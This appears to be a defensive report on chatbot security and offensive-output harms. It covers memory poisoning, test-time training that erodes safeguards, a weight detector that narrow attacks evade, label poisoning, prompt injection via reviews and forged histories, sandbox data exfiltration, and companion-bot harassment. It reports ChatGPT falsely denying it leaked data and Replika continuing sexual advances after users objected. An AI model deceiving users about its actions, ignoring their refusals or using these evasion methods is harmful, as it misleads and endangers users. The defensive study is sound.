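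Expiry limits how long a planted note that goes undetected can do harm. If a user has ten conversations a week and a planted note is relevant to a fifth of them, the note would enter about 104 conversations in a year, but only about nine if it expired after 30 days. The software must count from the day it wrote the note. If it restarts the count each time it retrieves a note, the planted notes it retrieves most often will last longest. Expiry also removes useful notes, such as one about a nut allergy, so the software should ask the user to renew those.

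Cleanup has to remove the planted note and everything derived from it. If the software keeps session records and lists which notes it used in each session, it can delete the planted note, discard later notes that depended on it, and rebuild the rest. Without that list, the safest option is to restore a copy of the memory from before the attack, although this loses whatever the chatbot has learned about the user since. Removing duplicate notes is a simple additional defense. *When Agents Remember Too Much* describes an earlier attack that worked only if the agent stored the same text hundreds of times.

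Microsoft advises users to look through their saved memories, delete any they don't recognise, and occasionally clear them all. This is sensible, but Microsoft concedes that people may not know how to check, so a company can't leave the job to them. It can make sure that no saved memory overrides its rules on offensive output by having a filter score each reply without seeing the user's memories. A planted preference for ethnic jokes, for example, would then have no effect on the filter.

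### Weights that change during a conversation

Test-time learning updates a model's weights rather than its notes while the model is in use. In the service that Feng and colleagues set up, each new adapter depends on the previous one and the user's latest message, just as each new memory depends on the previous one and the latest session. A user can read a suspicious note and delete it, but nobody can read an adapter, because it is a long list of numbers.

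In their experiments, each update is one training step that reduces

$$-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p_{\theta,\phi_{t-1}}(q_{t,i} \mid q_{t,<i})$$

where $q_{t,i}$ is the $i$-th of the message's $n$ tokens, and $p_{\theta,\phi_{t-1}}$ is its probability under the fixed weights $\theta$ and the adapter from the previous turn. The sum is large when the model finds the message hard to predict. Researchers often report the exponential of this average, called perplexity, which is roughly the number of tokens the model is hesitating between at each point. Training on a message full of building jargon makes the next message about building easier to predict. The service also gives extra weight to messages that the model predicts badly, so unusual text changes the adapter more.

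As of late 2026, no company has publicly documented a commercial chatbot that updates its weights during conversations. *Test-Time Training Undermines Safety Guardrails* (Antonelli, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, May 2026) reported that no dedicated service for this was available and that researchers were using ordinary fine-tuning services instead. The nearest documented case is Cursor, which still tests each version before release. A company could be doing it without saying so, but for now the experiments are best read as a warning about a design companies may adopt.

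### What live updates add to an attack

Feng and colleagues sent identical series of twelve hostile messages to pairs of sessions, one with updates switched on and one with fixed weights. Each series ended with a harmful request, and the service trained on the first eleven messages but not on that request. The researchers tested 100 harmful requests this way on four small open-weight models. The table shows how many of the 100 requests the models complied with, first with a single answer and then with ten more tries.

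| Model | One answer, fixed weights | One answer, updates on | Ten tries, fixed weights | Ten tries, updates on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 59 | 72 | 67 | 85 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 50 | 63 | 69 | 85 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 15 | 31 | 20 | 51 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 13 | 23 | 19 | 43 |

Weight updates raised the attacker's success rate by an average of 13 percentage points with one try and about 22 points with ten. The two Qwen models were already easy to manipulate when their weights were fixed, so the conversation accounted for most of the attacker's success against them. For Llama and Gemma, updates more than doubled the attacker's chance of success in ten tries.

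A further test confirmed that the increase in success rates came from the text the service learned from. The model still answered the hostile messages, but the service trained it instead on harmless questions on the same topic, harmful messages on another topic, or ordinary instructions. Success rates then stayed within 8 points of the fixed-weight rate for one answer and within 11 for ten tries, so updating the weights was not enough by itself to cause the increase. The updates also did not consistently help two other published multi-turn attacks, so the added risk depends on the attack.

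The effect was also narrow. When Qwen3-8B received a session's final request without the conversation before it, the adapter from that session raised compliance from 1% to 8%. When the same adapters were tested on the final requests of the other 99 sessions, compliance was only 2.1%.

The service discards the adapter after each session, so an attacker corrupts only his own session. A company that kept each user's adapter between sessions would lose this protection. The service would also train on whatever a user pasted into a message, so a stranger's document could leave a lasting change that the user could not see or delete.

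Antonelli and colleagues tested services that update a model's weights, answer one request and then restore the original weights. They tried each of 50 harmful requests ten times. When the service trained only on the request itself, the average share of requests that succeeded at least once rose from 4% to 17%. When the user could also choose other text for the service to train on, the share rose to 95% with one method and 93% with another.

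Training on the request alone has a smaller, unreliable effect. Qwen3-8B went from 0% to 16% after one training step on the request, but was at 2% (a single request) after five. Two larger models hardly changed. Letting the user choose the training text was dangerous at every model size. On a commercial fine-tuning service, it broke the safeguards of a 120-billion-weight model for less than two dollars, whereas training on the request alone had no effect on that model.

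### Learning from the majority answer

Some systems learn from the model's own answers instead of the user's words. *Amplification Effects in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Khattar, Rashid and colleagues, 2026) examines a method in which the software collects 64 answers to each question, treats the most common one as correct, and rewards answers that match it. This can improve a model at mathematics without anyone supplying the solutions. The researchers mixed harmful requests into the maths problems used to train five small models.

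They conclude that the method strengthens whatever the model already tends to do, and most of their results fit this. Qwen-1.5B complied with 36% of one set of harmful requests before training and 2% afterwards. On another set, its compliance rose from 82% to 94%.

But that was the only one of three cases in which a model that mostly complied got worse. In the other two, Llama-8B fell from 90% to 88% and Qwen-0.5B from 74% to 0%. The researchers' description of the voting explains this better than their summary does. The software compares only the ends of the answers. Refusals tend to end in the same few words, while harmful answers all end differently. Even if most answers comply, their votes are split, and a refusal can get the most votes. The method seems to strengthen the most uniform behaviour, which isn't always the most common.

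Training had other unwanted effects. Llama-3B solved 22% of the maths problems at the start and 31.5% after training on maths alone, but no more than 21.7% if the training data included harmful requests. An attacker could therefore make such a model worse at its job without getting one harmful answer. Even without hostile users, mixing in ordinary, harmless instructions raised Llama-3B's compliance with harmful requests from 4% to 20%, probably because the model learned to follow instructions of every kind.

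Khattar and colleagues also tried a simple filter that gave no reward unless the majority answer was a number. The filter worked when harmful requests came separately, but failed when one message combined a harmful request with a maths problem, because the answer then still ended in a number.

### Checking the text and checking the weights

A company that updates a chatbot's weights during use can check messages before the chatbot learns from them or check the weights afterwards, and Feng and colleagues tried both.

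They checked messages with Qwen3Guard, a publicly available safety classifier, and ended the session at the first message it flagged. It flagged all 100 attacks before the final request, at about the seventh message on average. They didn't report how often it flagged innocent messages, and the attackers didn't try to evade it. Weeks and colleagues' experiments with reworded insults suggest that a determined attacker would have more success.

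A company can make a filter that keeps messages out of training much stricter than one that blocks replies, because its mistakes do less harm. If it wrongly excludes a nurse's question about overdoses, the nurse still gets the same answer and the adapter learns slightly less. The service should discard the whole adapter after a serious flag, because earlier messages from the same attacker may already have changed it.

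Antonelli and colleagues had proposed checking the weights. Their detector uses 100 secret pairs of harmful requests and answers, and measures how much the perplexity of each answer falls when the service updates the model. If $D_i$ is the fall for pair $i$, the detector computes

$$d_h = \frac{\text{mean of } D_i}{\text{standard deviation of } D_i}$$

and raises an alarm when $d_h$ is above a set threshold. In their own tests it caught every attack, with false alarms on at most 2% of harmless updates.

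In Feng and colleagues' sessions on Qwen3-8B, the same detector missed all 100 attacks, including the 73 that succeeded. Neither recalibrating the threshold nor scoring every update separately helped. With separate scoring at the original threshold, the detector flagged 80% of the attacks and 81% of ordinary conversations.

A narrow attack can escape detection because the score is the mean drop in perplexity divided by its standard deviation. If an update lowers the perplexity of all 100 answers by about 3, with a standard deviation of 3, the score is 1, well above this model's threshold of 0.77. If it instead lowers the perplexity of one answer by 50 and leaves the other 99 unchanged, the mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 5, so the score is only 0.1. The attacks by Feng and colleagues mainly affected the request in their own session, while the 100 test pairs mostly concerned other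 topics. A detector might do better with test pairs close to the topic of the current conversation, but nobody in these studies tried that.

### When false labels overwhelm a learner

A learner that never resets is exposed to false data for as long as attackers keep sending it. In *Attacks on Online Learners*, Margiotta, Goldt and Sanguinetti (2023) worked out how much such a learner can withstand before it fails, using simple models that learn from a stream of labelled examples. In a chatbot product, a comparable part would be a toxicity filter that updates whenever users report a message as offensive or acceptable.

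Let $y$ be the honest label for a message, positive for offensive and negative for acceptable, and let the attacker want the opposite, $-y$. The attacker moves a label part of the way, to $(1-a)y + a(-y)$, where $a = 0$ leaves it alone and $a = 1$ reverses it. If he can do this to a fraction $\rho$ of the labels, the average label is

$$(1 - 2\rho a)\,y$$

A linear model that minimises its squared error settles on this average. With $\rho a = 0.4$, the filter's scores shrink to a fifth of their proper size but keep the right sign, so it still classifies every message correctly. With $\rho a = 0.6$, every score has the wrong sign, so every verdict is wrong. Accuracy collapses at $\rho a = 0.5$. A company that watched only the filter's accuracy would see nothing unusual before that point, so it should also watch whether the scores on a fixed set of trusted examples are shrinking.

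In the paper, altering labels costs the attacker something, because large changes are expensive or conspicuous. If $C$ measures that cost and the model learns from $P$ examples at a time, an attacker who looks only one step ahead moves the model, on average, this fraction of the way from the honest labels to his own:

$$d = \frac{1}{1 + \dfrac{CP}{\rho P + 2}}$$

With large batches, $d$ is close to $1/(1 + C/\rho)$, so controlling only a tenth of the labels, rather than all of them, has the same effect on $d$ as making $C$ ten times larger. Small batches help the attacker because he can tailor his change to a single example, but has to compromise when he applies the same change to a whole batch. With $C = 1$ and control of every label, he moves the model 75% of the way if it learns from one example at a time and 55% if it learns from ten. The advantage of large batches disappears if he can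 alter each label separately, as hostile users can, because they write their own messages and reports. For a chatbot, batches are useful mainly because they give the company time to check the data.

Margiotta and colleagues saw the same sudden collapse when they trained image classifiers to tell handwritten 1s from 7s and cats from dogs. They didn't test language models or include any defences, and their attacker could see the model's current state, which a chatbot's users can't, so the exact threshold will not carry over to a commercial product.

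The arithmetic suggests how much honest data a live filter needs. If users can only reverse a label and not exaggerate it, $a$ is at most 1, and the attacker must control more than half the labels on the targeted subject. A new insult for a small religious group might get 30 reports in its first week, and 20 hostile accounts could supply most of them. There would be little honest data to counteract the poisoned labels, as with the backdoors that Souly and colleagues planted.

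The company can respond by adding at least one staff label for every user label on the same subject. False reports then make up at most half of the labels, so in this simple model they can cancel the staff's labels but not reverse them. The new insult would need 30 staff labels, and the filter should wait for them before learning anything about the word.

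## Securing the software, data and accounts around the chatbot

Many chatbot breaches involve no learning. A chatbot with fixed weights and no memory can show one customer another's address if the software that fetches addresses has a fault. Sometimes the attacker barely uses the chatbot and logs in to the system behind it with a weak password. A company therefore has to protect the text its chatbot reads, the page that displays the replies, the records and services the chatbot can reach, the stored conversations, and the accounts of any supplier.

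### Text the model reads

Suppose the kitchen appliance shop's bot fetches a product page to answer a question about a kettle, and a review on that page contains an instruction to recommend a rival's kettle. The shop's database records that staff wrote the description and a stranger wrote the review, but the model receives both as a single sequence of tokens and predicts what comes next. ITPro's *NCSC issues urgent warning over growing AI prompt injection risks* quotes a British official as saying "there is only ever 'next token'".

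Websites have long had a similar problem called SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a form and the website runs them. Programmers can prevent it by sending the command and the visitor's text to the database separately. A language model has no separate channel for instructions, so developers label each message with a role: "system" for the company's instructions, "user" for the person's messages, "assistant" for the model's earlier replies and "tool" for material the software has fetched. They train the model to give system messages the most authority and fetched material the least.

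The training makes the model more likely to obey the right text, but doesn't guarantee it. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) calls such a model an "inherently confusable deputy", meaning that an outsider can get it to misuse powers it holds for someone else. The NCSC warns that prompt injection may never be fully preventable.

According to *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026), fewer than 1% of attacks reused from a public contest worked on recent Gemini models and some versions of Claude, but new attacks that adapted to the model still got through. A low success rate is also less reassuring when the attacker can keep trying. If each try has an independent 1% chance of success, an attacker who tries 300 times has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once.

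*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested defences against an automated attacker over 500 rounds. Every defence that relied on the model eventually failed, but the strongest held for 247 to 277 rounds, so a company that stopped testing after 200 would have thought them secure. With a filter on the model's output, nothing leaked in 15,000 attacks. Filters are better suited to preventing leaks than to blocking misleading or insulting sentences, because a company can specify what must stay secret but can't list every such sentence.

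### Reviews and forged conversations on public websites

Small businesses often add a chatbot to their website with a plugin, ready-made software that connects the site to a commercial model. *When AI Meets the Web* (Kaya, Landerer and colleagues, 2025), a survey from the University of California, Santa Barbara, examined 17 such plugins and found them on 10,417 websites in August 2024.

Fifteen of the plugins could collect a site's text automatically, without separating what the owner wrote from what visitors wrote. To test this in practice, the researchers chose 100 online shops with working bots from the most popular plugin. Thirty-six of the shops displayed customer reviews on their product pages. When the researchers asked those shops' bots about particular customers' complaints, 13 replied with details from the reviews, so at least 13% of the 100 bots had visitors' text in their source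 material.

The researchers planted nothing on these sites, so the figure measures exposure rather than attacks. *Wild Chatbots* (Landerer, Martinez and colleagues), an earlier poster by some of the same researchers, did report one site with poisoned source material among the 28 checked.

Kaya and colleagues then simulated a shop that sold water bottles. They added a product comment designed to make the bot search for a competing brand and show the results to an innocent customer. When the software added the comment to the system prompt, as several plugins do, the attack worked in 28–41% of trials on average across 11 models, depending on the other settings. When the software labelled the comment as tool output, the rate was 6–13%. Correct labelling takes almost no effort, but the remaining rate is still far too high if the bot can do anything important.

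Eight plugins stored the conversation in the visitor's browser, which sent it back with each new message. They didn't check whether the visitor had changed it. An attacker could therefore forge earlier replies from the bot and, in seven of the plugins, system messages too. The table shows how often attacks on the simulated shop succeeded, averaged over the same 11 models.

| Attacker's aim | Shop's instructions to the bot | Attack in an ordinary message | Attack in a forged earlier reply |
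|---|---|---|---|
| Make the bot write program code | Basic | 10% | 59% |
| Make the bot write program code | Stay within its role | 0% | 38% |
| Make the bot write program code | Stay within its role and never write code | 0% | 15% |
| Make the bot send staff a planted link | Basic | 37% | 48% |
| Make the bot send staff a planted link | Stay within its role | 38% | 67% |
| Make the bot send staff a planted link | Stay within its role and never write code | 37% | 71% |

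Stricter instructions helped keep the bot on task but did not protect the notification tool. The models differed much more than the averages show. All three Gemini models sent the link every time an ordinary message contained the attack, while the five OpenAI models did so in only 2 of 150 trials. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so the ranking may have changed since.

Developers can fix this by keeping the conversation on the server, or by attaching to each message a code that the visitor can't forge. The developers of the most popular plugin moved its conversations to the server within about two months of hearing from the researchers. The developers of another replied that some customers' workflows depended on changing messages, and added only a warning in the log. By the survey's counts, the seven unfixed plugins were on about 5,700 sites in April 2025. Fewer people were at risk than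 this suggests, because only 125 of the 200 sites the researchers spot-checked had a working chatbot.

To keep reviews out, the researchers built a program that finds the parts of a page that visitors wrote. It made one false identification on 30 test pages and cost about five cents a page. An easier option for the kitchen shop is to give its bot only the pages its staff wrote.

Some stories about hijacked bots are false. In 2026, viral posts claimed that McDonald's support bot would write code for free. According to Fast Company's *No, McDonald's AI bot didn't go rogue*, a source familiar with the matter said an internal investigation found no evidence of this. Chipotle denied a nearly identical claim, saying its bot did not use generative AI at all. But the article treats similar reports about Amazon's shopping assistant, Rufus, as genuine.

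### Text the model writes into a web page

A browser treats some text as words to display and some as code to run. If a chat window inserts the model's reply straight into the page, an attacker who controls the reply may be able to run code in the browser of whoever reads it.

The security company Pen Test Partners found this fault in the train operator Eurostar's support bot, according to TechRadar's *Eurostar chatbot security flaws almost left customers exposed to possible security threats*. The bot also checked only the latest messages in a conversation, so a visitor could alter older ones, much as with the eight plugins. Eurostar had not connected the bot to its customer database, which limited the harm, and has since dealt with the faults.

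A company should treat a model's reply as untrusted, even when the person chatting is honest, because the reply may contain text from a malicious web page. The software can display replies as plain text with only a few kinds of formatting, such as bold type, and remove links to sites the company hasn't approved. It should also refuse to load images from unknown addresses, since a request for an image can send private text to the server that hosts it.

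### Records the chatbot can fetch

McHire is a recruitment service that 90% of McDonald's franchisees use. Applicants chat with Olivia, a Paradox.ai bot that collects their contact details and available shifts. In *Would you like an IDOR with that?*, the security researchers Ian Carroll and Sam Curry report that their attempts at prompt injection failed, apparently because Olivia could give only preset replies.

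Carroll and Curry then found a login page for Paradox.ai's staff and logged in with "123456" as both username and password. This opened a test account, which should have given them access only to test data. But the software fetched applicants' records by number without checking whether the account was allowed to see them. Their own test application had a number just above 64 million, and lower numbers brought up other people's names, phone numbers and email addresses.

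Carroll and Curry say that they could have retrieved the personal data of more than 64 million applicants. Paradox.ai disputes this in its statement, *Responsible Security Update* (2025), saying that the system held chat records, not job applications, and that most contained no personal information. The number of people whose data was accessible is therefore uncertain. The researchers downloaded seven records, five of which contained personal details, and the company says that nobody else used the account.

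They reported the faults on 30 June 2025. The password stopped working within two hours, and Paradox.ai confirmed by the next evening that it had fixed both faults. It also promised a security contact and rewards for people who report faults. Nobody had logged in to the test account since 2019, and the company's earlier security tests had missed the fault in the record system.

A better password would have kept these researchers out, but any other McHire customer could still have read everyone's records. The server has to check on every request that the user is allowed to see that record. Hard-to-guess record numbers slow an attacker down but don't replace this check.

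Japan's Information-technology Promotion Agency, discussing a flaw in Microsoft's Copilot, says there is no known way to make an AI system itself keep confidential input strictly separate from other input. It advises organisations to use separate systems for sensitive and ordinary work. *Wild Chatbots* found a simpler failure, in which three plugins used by more than 250 university websites exposed the documents that administrators had uploaded. A company should assume that a determined user can read anything it puts in a public bot's context.

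### Services the chatbot can act on

Prompt injection does more damage when the model can send messages, change records or spend money. Website bots are gaining these powers quickly. The most popular plugin in the survey introduced tools in February 2025, and by April the researchers had found 144 bots that used them. Forty-two of these bots had tools built by the site's own developers, for jobs such as tracking orders.

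A tool that seems isolated may still leak data. ChatGPT can run program code in an environment that was supposed to have no internet connection. The security company Check Point found that code there could look up website names, and that an attacker could hide private data in the lookups. Infosecurity Magazine's *ChatGPT Security Issue Enabled Data Theft via Single Prompt* describes a demonstration in which text that a user might copy from a website made ChatGPT send out details from a patient's laboratory results. When the researchers asked ChatGPT whether it had sent the data to anyone, it said no. Only a record of the network traffic could have given a reliable answer. OpenAI fixed the fault on 20 February 2026, and it is not known whether anyone had exploited it.

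Least access means giving the model only the data and powers that its job requires. Ordinary software enforces the limits, so they don't depend on the model recognising an attack. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) tested one such defence, Progent. Without it, attacks succeeded about 26% of the time on average across three applications (58% in workplace messaging, 19% in banking and 0% in an office application). With Progent, the average was 4.2% for standard attacks and 2.6% for attacks designed to get around it.

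This is encouraging, though the researchers wrote only one template for the adaptive attack, and another might succeed more often. Some attacks also succeeded despite the defence. A limit can't separate harmful actions from legitimate ones if the rules permit both, so the company has to choose rules under which permitted actions can do little harm. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Raises Alarms Over Prompt Injection Attacks* reports the NCSC's advice that a language model may be the wrong tool where a company cannot tolerate the remaining risk.

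### Stored conversations

On 20 March 2023, OpenAI took ChatGPT offline because some users could see the titles of other people's chats. The cause was a software bug rather than an attack. ChatGPT used a cache, a fast temporary store, to avoid searching its main database for every request. Requests to the cache shared a set of connections. If the software cancelled a request at the wrong moment, the answer stayed in the connection, and the next request could receive it. This usually caused an error, but if the leftover data was of the expected type, the software accepted it, even when it belonged to another user.

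The fault was in a widely used open-source library, and a change OpenAI made at 1 a.m. that Monday had sharply increased the number of cancelled requests. The first message of a new conversation may also have appeared in another person's history. The fault may have exposed payment details, such as a name, an address and the last four digits of a card number, for 1.2% of the paying subscribers active during a nine-hour window. OpenAI believed the number of people whose details someone else actually saw was extremely low.

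OpenAI worked with the library's maintainers to fix the bug, searched its own logs for misdirected messages and notified the people affected. It also added a check that data from the cache belongs to the user who requested it. This check is the most useful part of the repair for other companies because it would also catch other bugs that mix up customers' data.

Deleting conversations sooner limits what any such failure can expose. With 3,000 conversations a month, the kitchen shop holds about 3,000 at a time if it deletes them after a month and 108,000 if it keeps them for three years. Its employee reads rejected answers every month, so keeping conversations for 60 days leaves enough time for that review. The shop can keep the improved help pages indefinitely without keeping the complaints that led to them. It should also remove passwords and card numbers before storing a conversation, since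 customers will type them even without being asked.

### The supplier's accounts

In August 2025, thieves used credentials from Salesloft, which supplies the AI chat agent Drift, to take data from Salesloft's customers. Many businesses had connected Drift to Salesforce, where they keep customer records. Drift held a token for each connection, a digital key that lets one service use another without a password.

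According to The Hacker News (2025), the intruders had access to Salesloft's account on GitHub, a service for storing program code, from March to June. They later entered Drift's cloud systems and took the tokens. *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports that between 8 and 18 August the intruders exported large amounts of data from Salesforce and searched it for passwords and access keys to other services. The data included support cases, where customers may well have pasted such secrets while asking for help.

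Salesloft and Salesforce cancelled Drift's tokens on 20 August. Eight days later, Google found that the thieves had also used Drift's tokens to reach a very small number of email accounts, and advised customers to treat every token connected to Drift as stolen. The Hacker News reported that Google knew of more than 700 organisations that might be affected. By September, 22 had confirmed that they were. According to SecurityWeek, Salesloft said that a weakness in Drift was not the cause. That may be true of the chat software, but the thieves took the tokens from Drift's own cloud systems, so a customer could have lost data even if it had run its bot perfectly.

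Before connecting a supplier's bot, a company should ask which tokens the supplier will hold, what each one permits and when it expires. A token that can read order statuses but not support cases would have been much less useful to these thieves. The company also needs to know how to cancel every token without waiting for the supplier. It should also ask about the supplier's old test accounts and its employees' security. Paradox.ai called the McHire fault an isolated incident, but Krebs on Security (2025) reported other recent breaches involving Paradox.ai employees in Vietnam.

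### A support bot that can issue refunds

Suppose the kitchen shop wants its bot to look up orders and issue refunds. The customer logs in first, and the shop's software adds the account number to every lookup. The model can't supply a different number, so even a manipulated model can fetch only orders that this customer could already see. The lookup returns only the item, the date and the delivery status, because the bot doesn't need the address or card details.

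The model can request a refund, but a separate program, written in ordinary code, approves or rejects it. This program doesn't use the conversation as input, so a customer can't change the result by convincing the bot that he is the managing director. It checks that the order belongs to the account, that the warehouse scanned the returned item before the deadline, and that the shop hasn't already refunded it. If all three checks pass, the program refunds the purchase price to the original card.

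Some claims are harder to check because the shop's records can't show, for example, whether a gasket arrived torn. The shop may still want to refund parts costing less than £20 without asking for them back. For these parts, the program allows one refund per account per month and £200 a day across all accounts, and sends any further requests to an employee. If the shop usually gets three such claims a day, they total less than £60, well under the daily limit.

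Suppose an attacker has 200 accounts with one genuine order each, and finds a message that works every time. He could claim nearly £4,000 in an afternoon if there were no daily limit, but the limit holds him to at most £200 a day, or £600 over a three-day weekend if nobody is watching. He could also use up the limit so that honest customers have to wait for an employee, which is annoying but cheap to put right.

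The bot may still promise a refund that the program has refused, and what the shop then owes is a legal question. The shop can reduce confusion by displaying the program's decision directly on the page, next to what the model writes.

The shop can test these limits without prompt injections by replacing the model with a short script that requests a refund on every order number, including other customers' orders and items that nobody has returned. If the program pays a claim that the rules forbid, the fault is in the program, and better instructions to the model won't fix it.

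## Working out whom offensive output harms, and how much

The harm from an offensive reply depends on who reads it and whom it is about, so it is harder to measure than the loss from a fraudulent refund, which the kitchen shop can find in its accounts. A company needs at least a rough estimate of the harm before it can decide which replies to block and which complaints to treat as urgent.

### Who can be hurt

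Suppose someone on a public social network asks a chatbot about a local councillor, and the chatbot replies with a crude insult about her being Muslim. The user may have wanted a laugh, or may be a Muslim who asked a sincere question. The councillor took no part in the conversation, but anyone who searches for her name may now find the insult. It also demeans other Muslims in the town, whether or not they like her. Bystanders, some of them children, may see it as they scroll past the thread. The reply could also damage the reputation of the company, whose name is on it.

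Far fewer people would read an insult in a private chat than in public, but a toxicity classifier that uses only the text would give it the same score in both cases.

*Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research which found that the people AI systems harm are often not the users. Harm to named people like the councillor is poorly measured, and the evidence is mostly single cases, such as Tay's accusation against Taylor Swift.

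### Starting the offence, agreeing with it, or giving dangerous advice

*Anticipating Safety Issues in E2E Conversational AI* (Dinan, Abercrombie and colleagues, 2021) sorts harmful replies by the chatbot's part in the conversation. In the instigator effect, also called the Tay effect, the chatbot produces the harmful content itself. In one example, which contains no insult, a chatbot called Alana read out a news article that said Santa Claus was dead. Most adults wouldn't be bothered by this, but a small child might be very upset.

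In the yea-sayer effect, a chatbot agrees with something harmful that the user has said, or otherwise responds badly to it. Dinan and colleagues also call this the ELIZA effect, after a 1966 program that reflected people's statements back to them. When researchers told Microsoft's chatbot Zo that women exaggerate their problems at work, it answered with a mild curse against women. Often the reply is harmless by itself. "I agree with you!" is offensive only after a hateful remark, so a filter has to check both the remark and the reply.

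The impostor effect occurs when a chatbot gives unsafe advice in a serious situation and the user trusts it. In a study that Dinan and colleagues cite, a participant told Apple's assistant Siri about taking a strong opioid painkiller and asked how many drinks would be all right that evening. Siri set an alarm for 10 p.m., and the participant concluded that drinking was safe until then. The study's researchers rated the potential harm as death. A toxicity filter would not have blocked the exchange, because nothing in it was offensive.

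Dinan and colleagues note that people disagree about whether a remark is offensive, and that cultures have different norms about agreeing with one, whereas bad advice often does measurable harm. The remedies differ too. Cleaner training data can make a chatbot less likely to make offensive remarks unprompted, but an earlier chatbot trained on filtered data still responded badly when users were abusive. A chatbot has to recognise the situation to avoid agreeing with a bigot or giving a patient bad advice. Dinan and colleagues later built tests for all three effects into SafetyKit, a set of tools, according to the *Report from the NSF Future Directions Workshop on Automatic Evaluation of Dialog* (2022).

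### Harassment by companion chatbots

Replika, an app that offers each user an artificial friend or partner, had more than 10 million registered users by October 2024. Namvarpour, Pauwels and Razi (2025), in *AI-induced Sexual Harassment*, searched its reviews for complaints of unwanted sexual behaviour by the chatbot. They started with 154,315 English reviews posted on the US Google Play Store between September 2017 and October 2023. After dropping very short and very long reviews, they kept the 35,105 that software classed as negative. A language model picked out 1,040 possible complaints, and human readers confirmed 800.

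In 177 of these, the chatbot persisted after the user objected. Another 85 complaints described safety features that failed. Users voted the advances down, typed "stop" or set the relationship to "friend" or "brother", but Replika continued. Ninety-three reviewers said that the flirting led to an offer of a paid subscription. Twenty-one said they were minors, and some people reported that the chatbot continued after they told it they were under age.

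All of this is self-reported. Namvarpour and colleagues read reviews rather than conversations, and 317 of the complaints were too short to show what had happened. The reviews are good evidence that some people felt harassed, because users know best how they felt, but poor evidence of how often it happened. The 800 complaints make up 2.3% of the negative reviews and 0.8% of all reviews of suitable length, but neither figure is the share of users harassed, since most users never write a review. The language model may also have missed some complaints, because, apart from a trial on 500 reviews, people checked only those it had flagged.

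Complaints surged around September 2022, when Replika's characters began to send "selfies", including erotic ones from female characters. According to the study's timeline, complaints peaked that December, at 2.97% of the month's reviews, when male characters got the same feature. Newspapers then covered the story, Italy's data protection authority barred Replika from using Italians' personal data, and Replika's developer, Luka, restricted sexual role-play. Complaints fell sharply. Publicity should have increased complaints, so Luka's design decisions are the most likely explanation for both the rise and the fall, though this was not a controlled experiment.

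For *The Dark Side of AI Companionship*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024) collected 35,390 excerpts of conversations with Replika, many of them screenshots, that 10,149 users had posted on a Reddit forum. People coded 2,000 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-4o coded the rest. The researchers classed 10,371 excerpts, or 29.3%, as containing harmful behaviour.

| Behaviour | Excerpts |
|---|---|
| False or misleading claims | 1,931 |
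| Sexual misconduct | 1,678 |
| Disregard for the user's feelings | 1,358 |
| Simulating or endorsing theft, cruelty to animals and similar acts | 1,036 |
| Simulating or endorsing physical violence | 825 |
| Verbal abuse | 658 |
| Simulating or endorsing drug or alcohol abuse | 468 |
| Prejudiced opinions | 314 |
| Encouraging or making light of self-harm | 304 |

The table leaves out four smaller or less relevant categories, among them "infidelity" by the chatbot. Sexual misconduct, verbal abuse and prejudiced opinions are closest to offensive output as this report defines it. Together they account for 2,650 excerpts, about 7% of all those collected.

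Even for this forum, 29.3% is probably too high. Human coders found harm in only 454 of 2,000 randomly chosen excerpts, or 23%, so the model seems to have labeled excerpts harmful more often than they did. Users also chose which moments to share, and some had provoked the chatbot on purpose, for instance in a popular game where they handed it a virtual weapon to see what it would do.

Zhang and colleagues also asked who had started each harmful exchange and how far the chatbot joined in. When a user praised the Nazi leader Heinrich Himmler, Replika said that it loved him too. This is the yea-sayer effect in a private chat, and the user was presumably not offended. If the reply did harm, it was by making the user surer of views that other people will have to deal with. Zhang and colleagues worry about this kind of reinforcement but did not measure how any of the conversations affected people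 afterwards.

### Chatbots and antisemitic claims

The Anti-Defamation League (ADL), an American organisation that campaigns against antisemitism, tested more systematically whether models agree with hateful ideas. Its *Six Leading AI Models Show Varied Ability to Detect and Counter Antisemitism* (2026) reports on more than 25,000 chats with six models between August and October 2025. Human and AI evaluators judged how well each model recognised and rebutted antisemitic and extremist claims. Claude scored highest, with 80 out of 100. Jewish Insider (2026) gives ChatGPT's score as 57 and Grok's as 21, the lowest.

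The models did worst when testers asked for a summary of a document. Some gave arguments for hateful theories, such as the claim that Jews control the financial system, without indicating that anything was wrong with them. Some also wrote video scripts in which a presenter blamed economic collapses on Jewish-controlled banks.

ADL says it imitated average users, not malicious ones. But its researchers chose the subjects, so the scores measure how a model responds once a user raises a conspiracy theory, not how often users do. A low score doesn't necessarily mean that a model is often abusive, because models also lose credit for failing to argue back. The scores also depend on ADL's categories, which count bias against Zionism as a form of antisemitism. Someone with a different definition would score some replies differently.

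ADL's chief executive, Jonathan Greenblatt, said that the models' handling of such material "has offline consequences". The index did not test this claim. Evidence on how hateful text affects the people who read it has to come from studies of text written by humans.

### What reading hateful text does

*Exposure to hate in online and traditional media* (Madriaza, Hassan and colleagues, 2025) combined 55 studies published between 1996 and 2021, keeping experiments separate from correlational studies. Experiments can show that exposure causes an effect, because researchers decide who reads the hateful material. In correlational studies, people came across hate on their own, and those who sought it out may already have been different.

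They expressed each result as a standardised difference:

$$d = \frac{\bar{x}_{\text{exposed}} - \bar{x}_{\text{unexposed}}}{s}$$

Here the $\bar{x}$ terms are the two groups' average scores, and $s$ is the typical spread of scores within a group.

| Outcome | Type of study | Results combined | $d$ | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative attitudes to the targeted group | Experiments | 8 | 0.41 | 0.005 to 0.82 |
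| Negative stereotypes | Experiments | 9 | 0.28 | −0.02 to 0.59 |
| Trust between groups | Experiments | 2 | −0.31 | −0.56 to −0.06 |
| Depressive symptoms | Experiments | 2 | 1.11 | 0.80 to 1.42 |
| Violent behaviour offline | Correlational | 2 | 0.47 | 0.33 to 0.61 |

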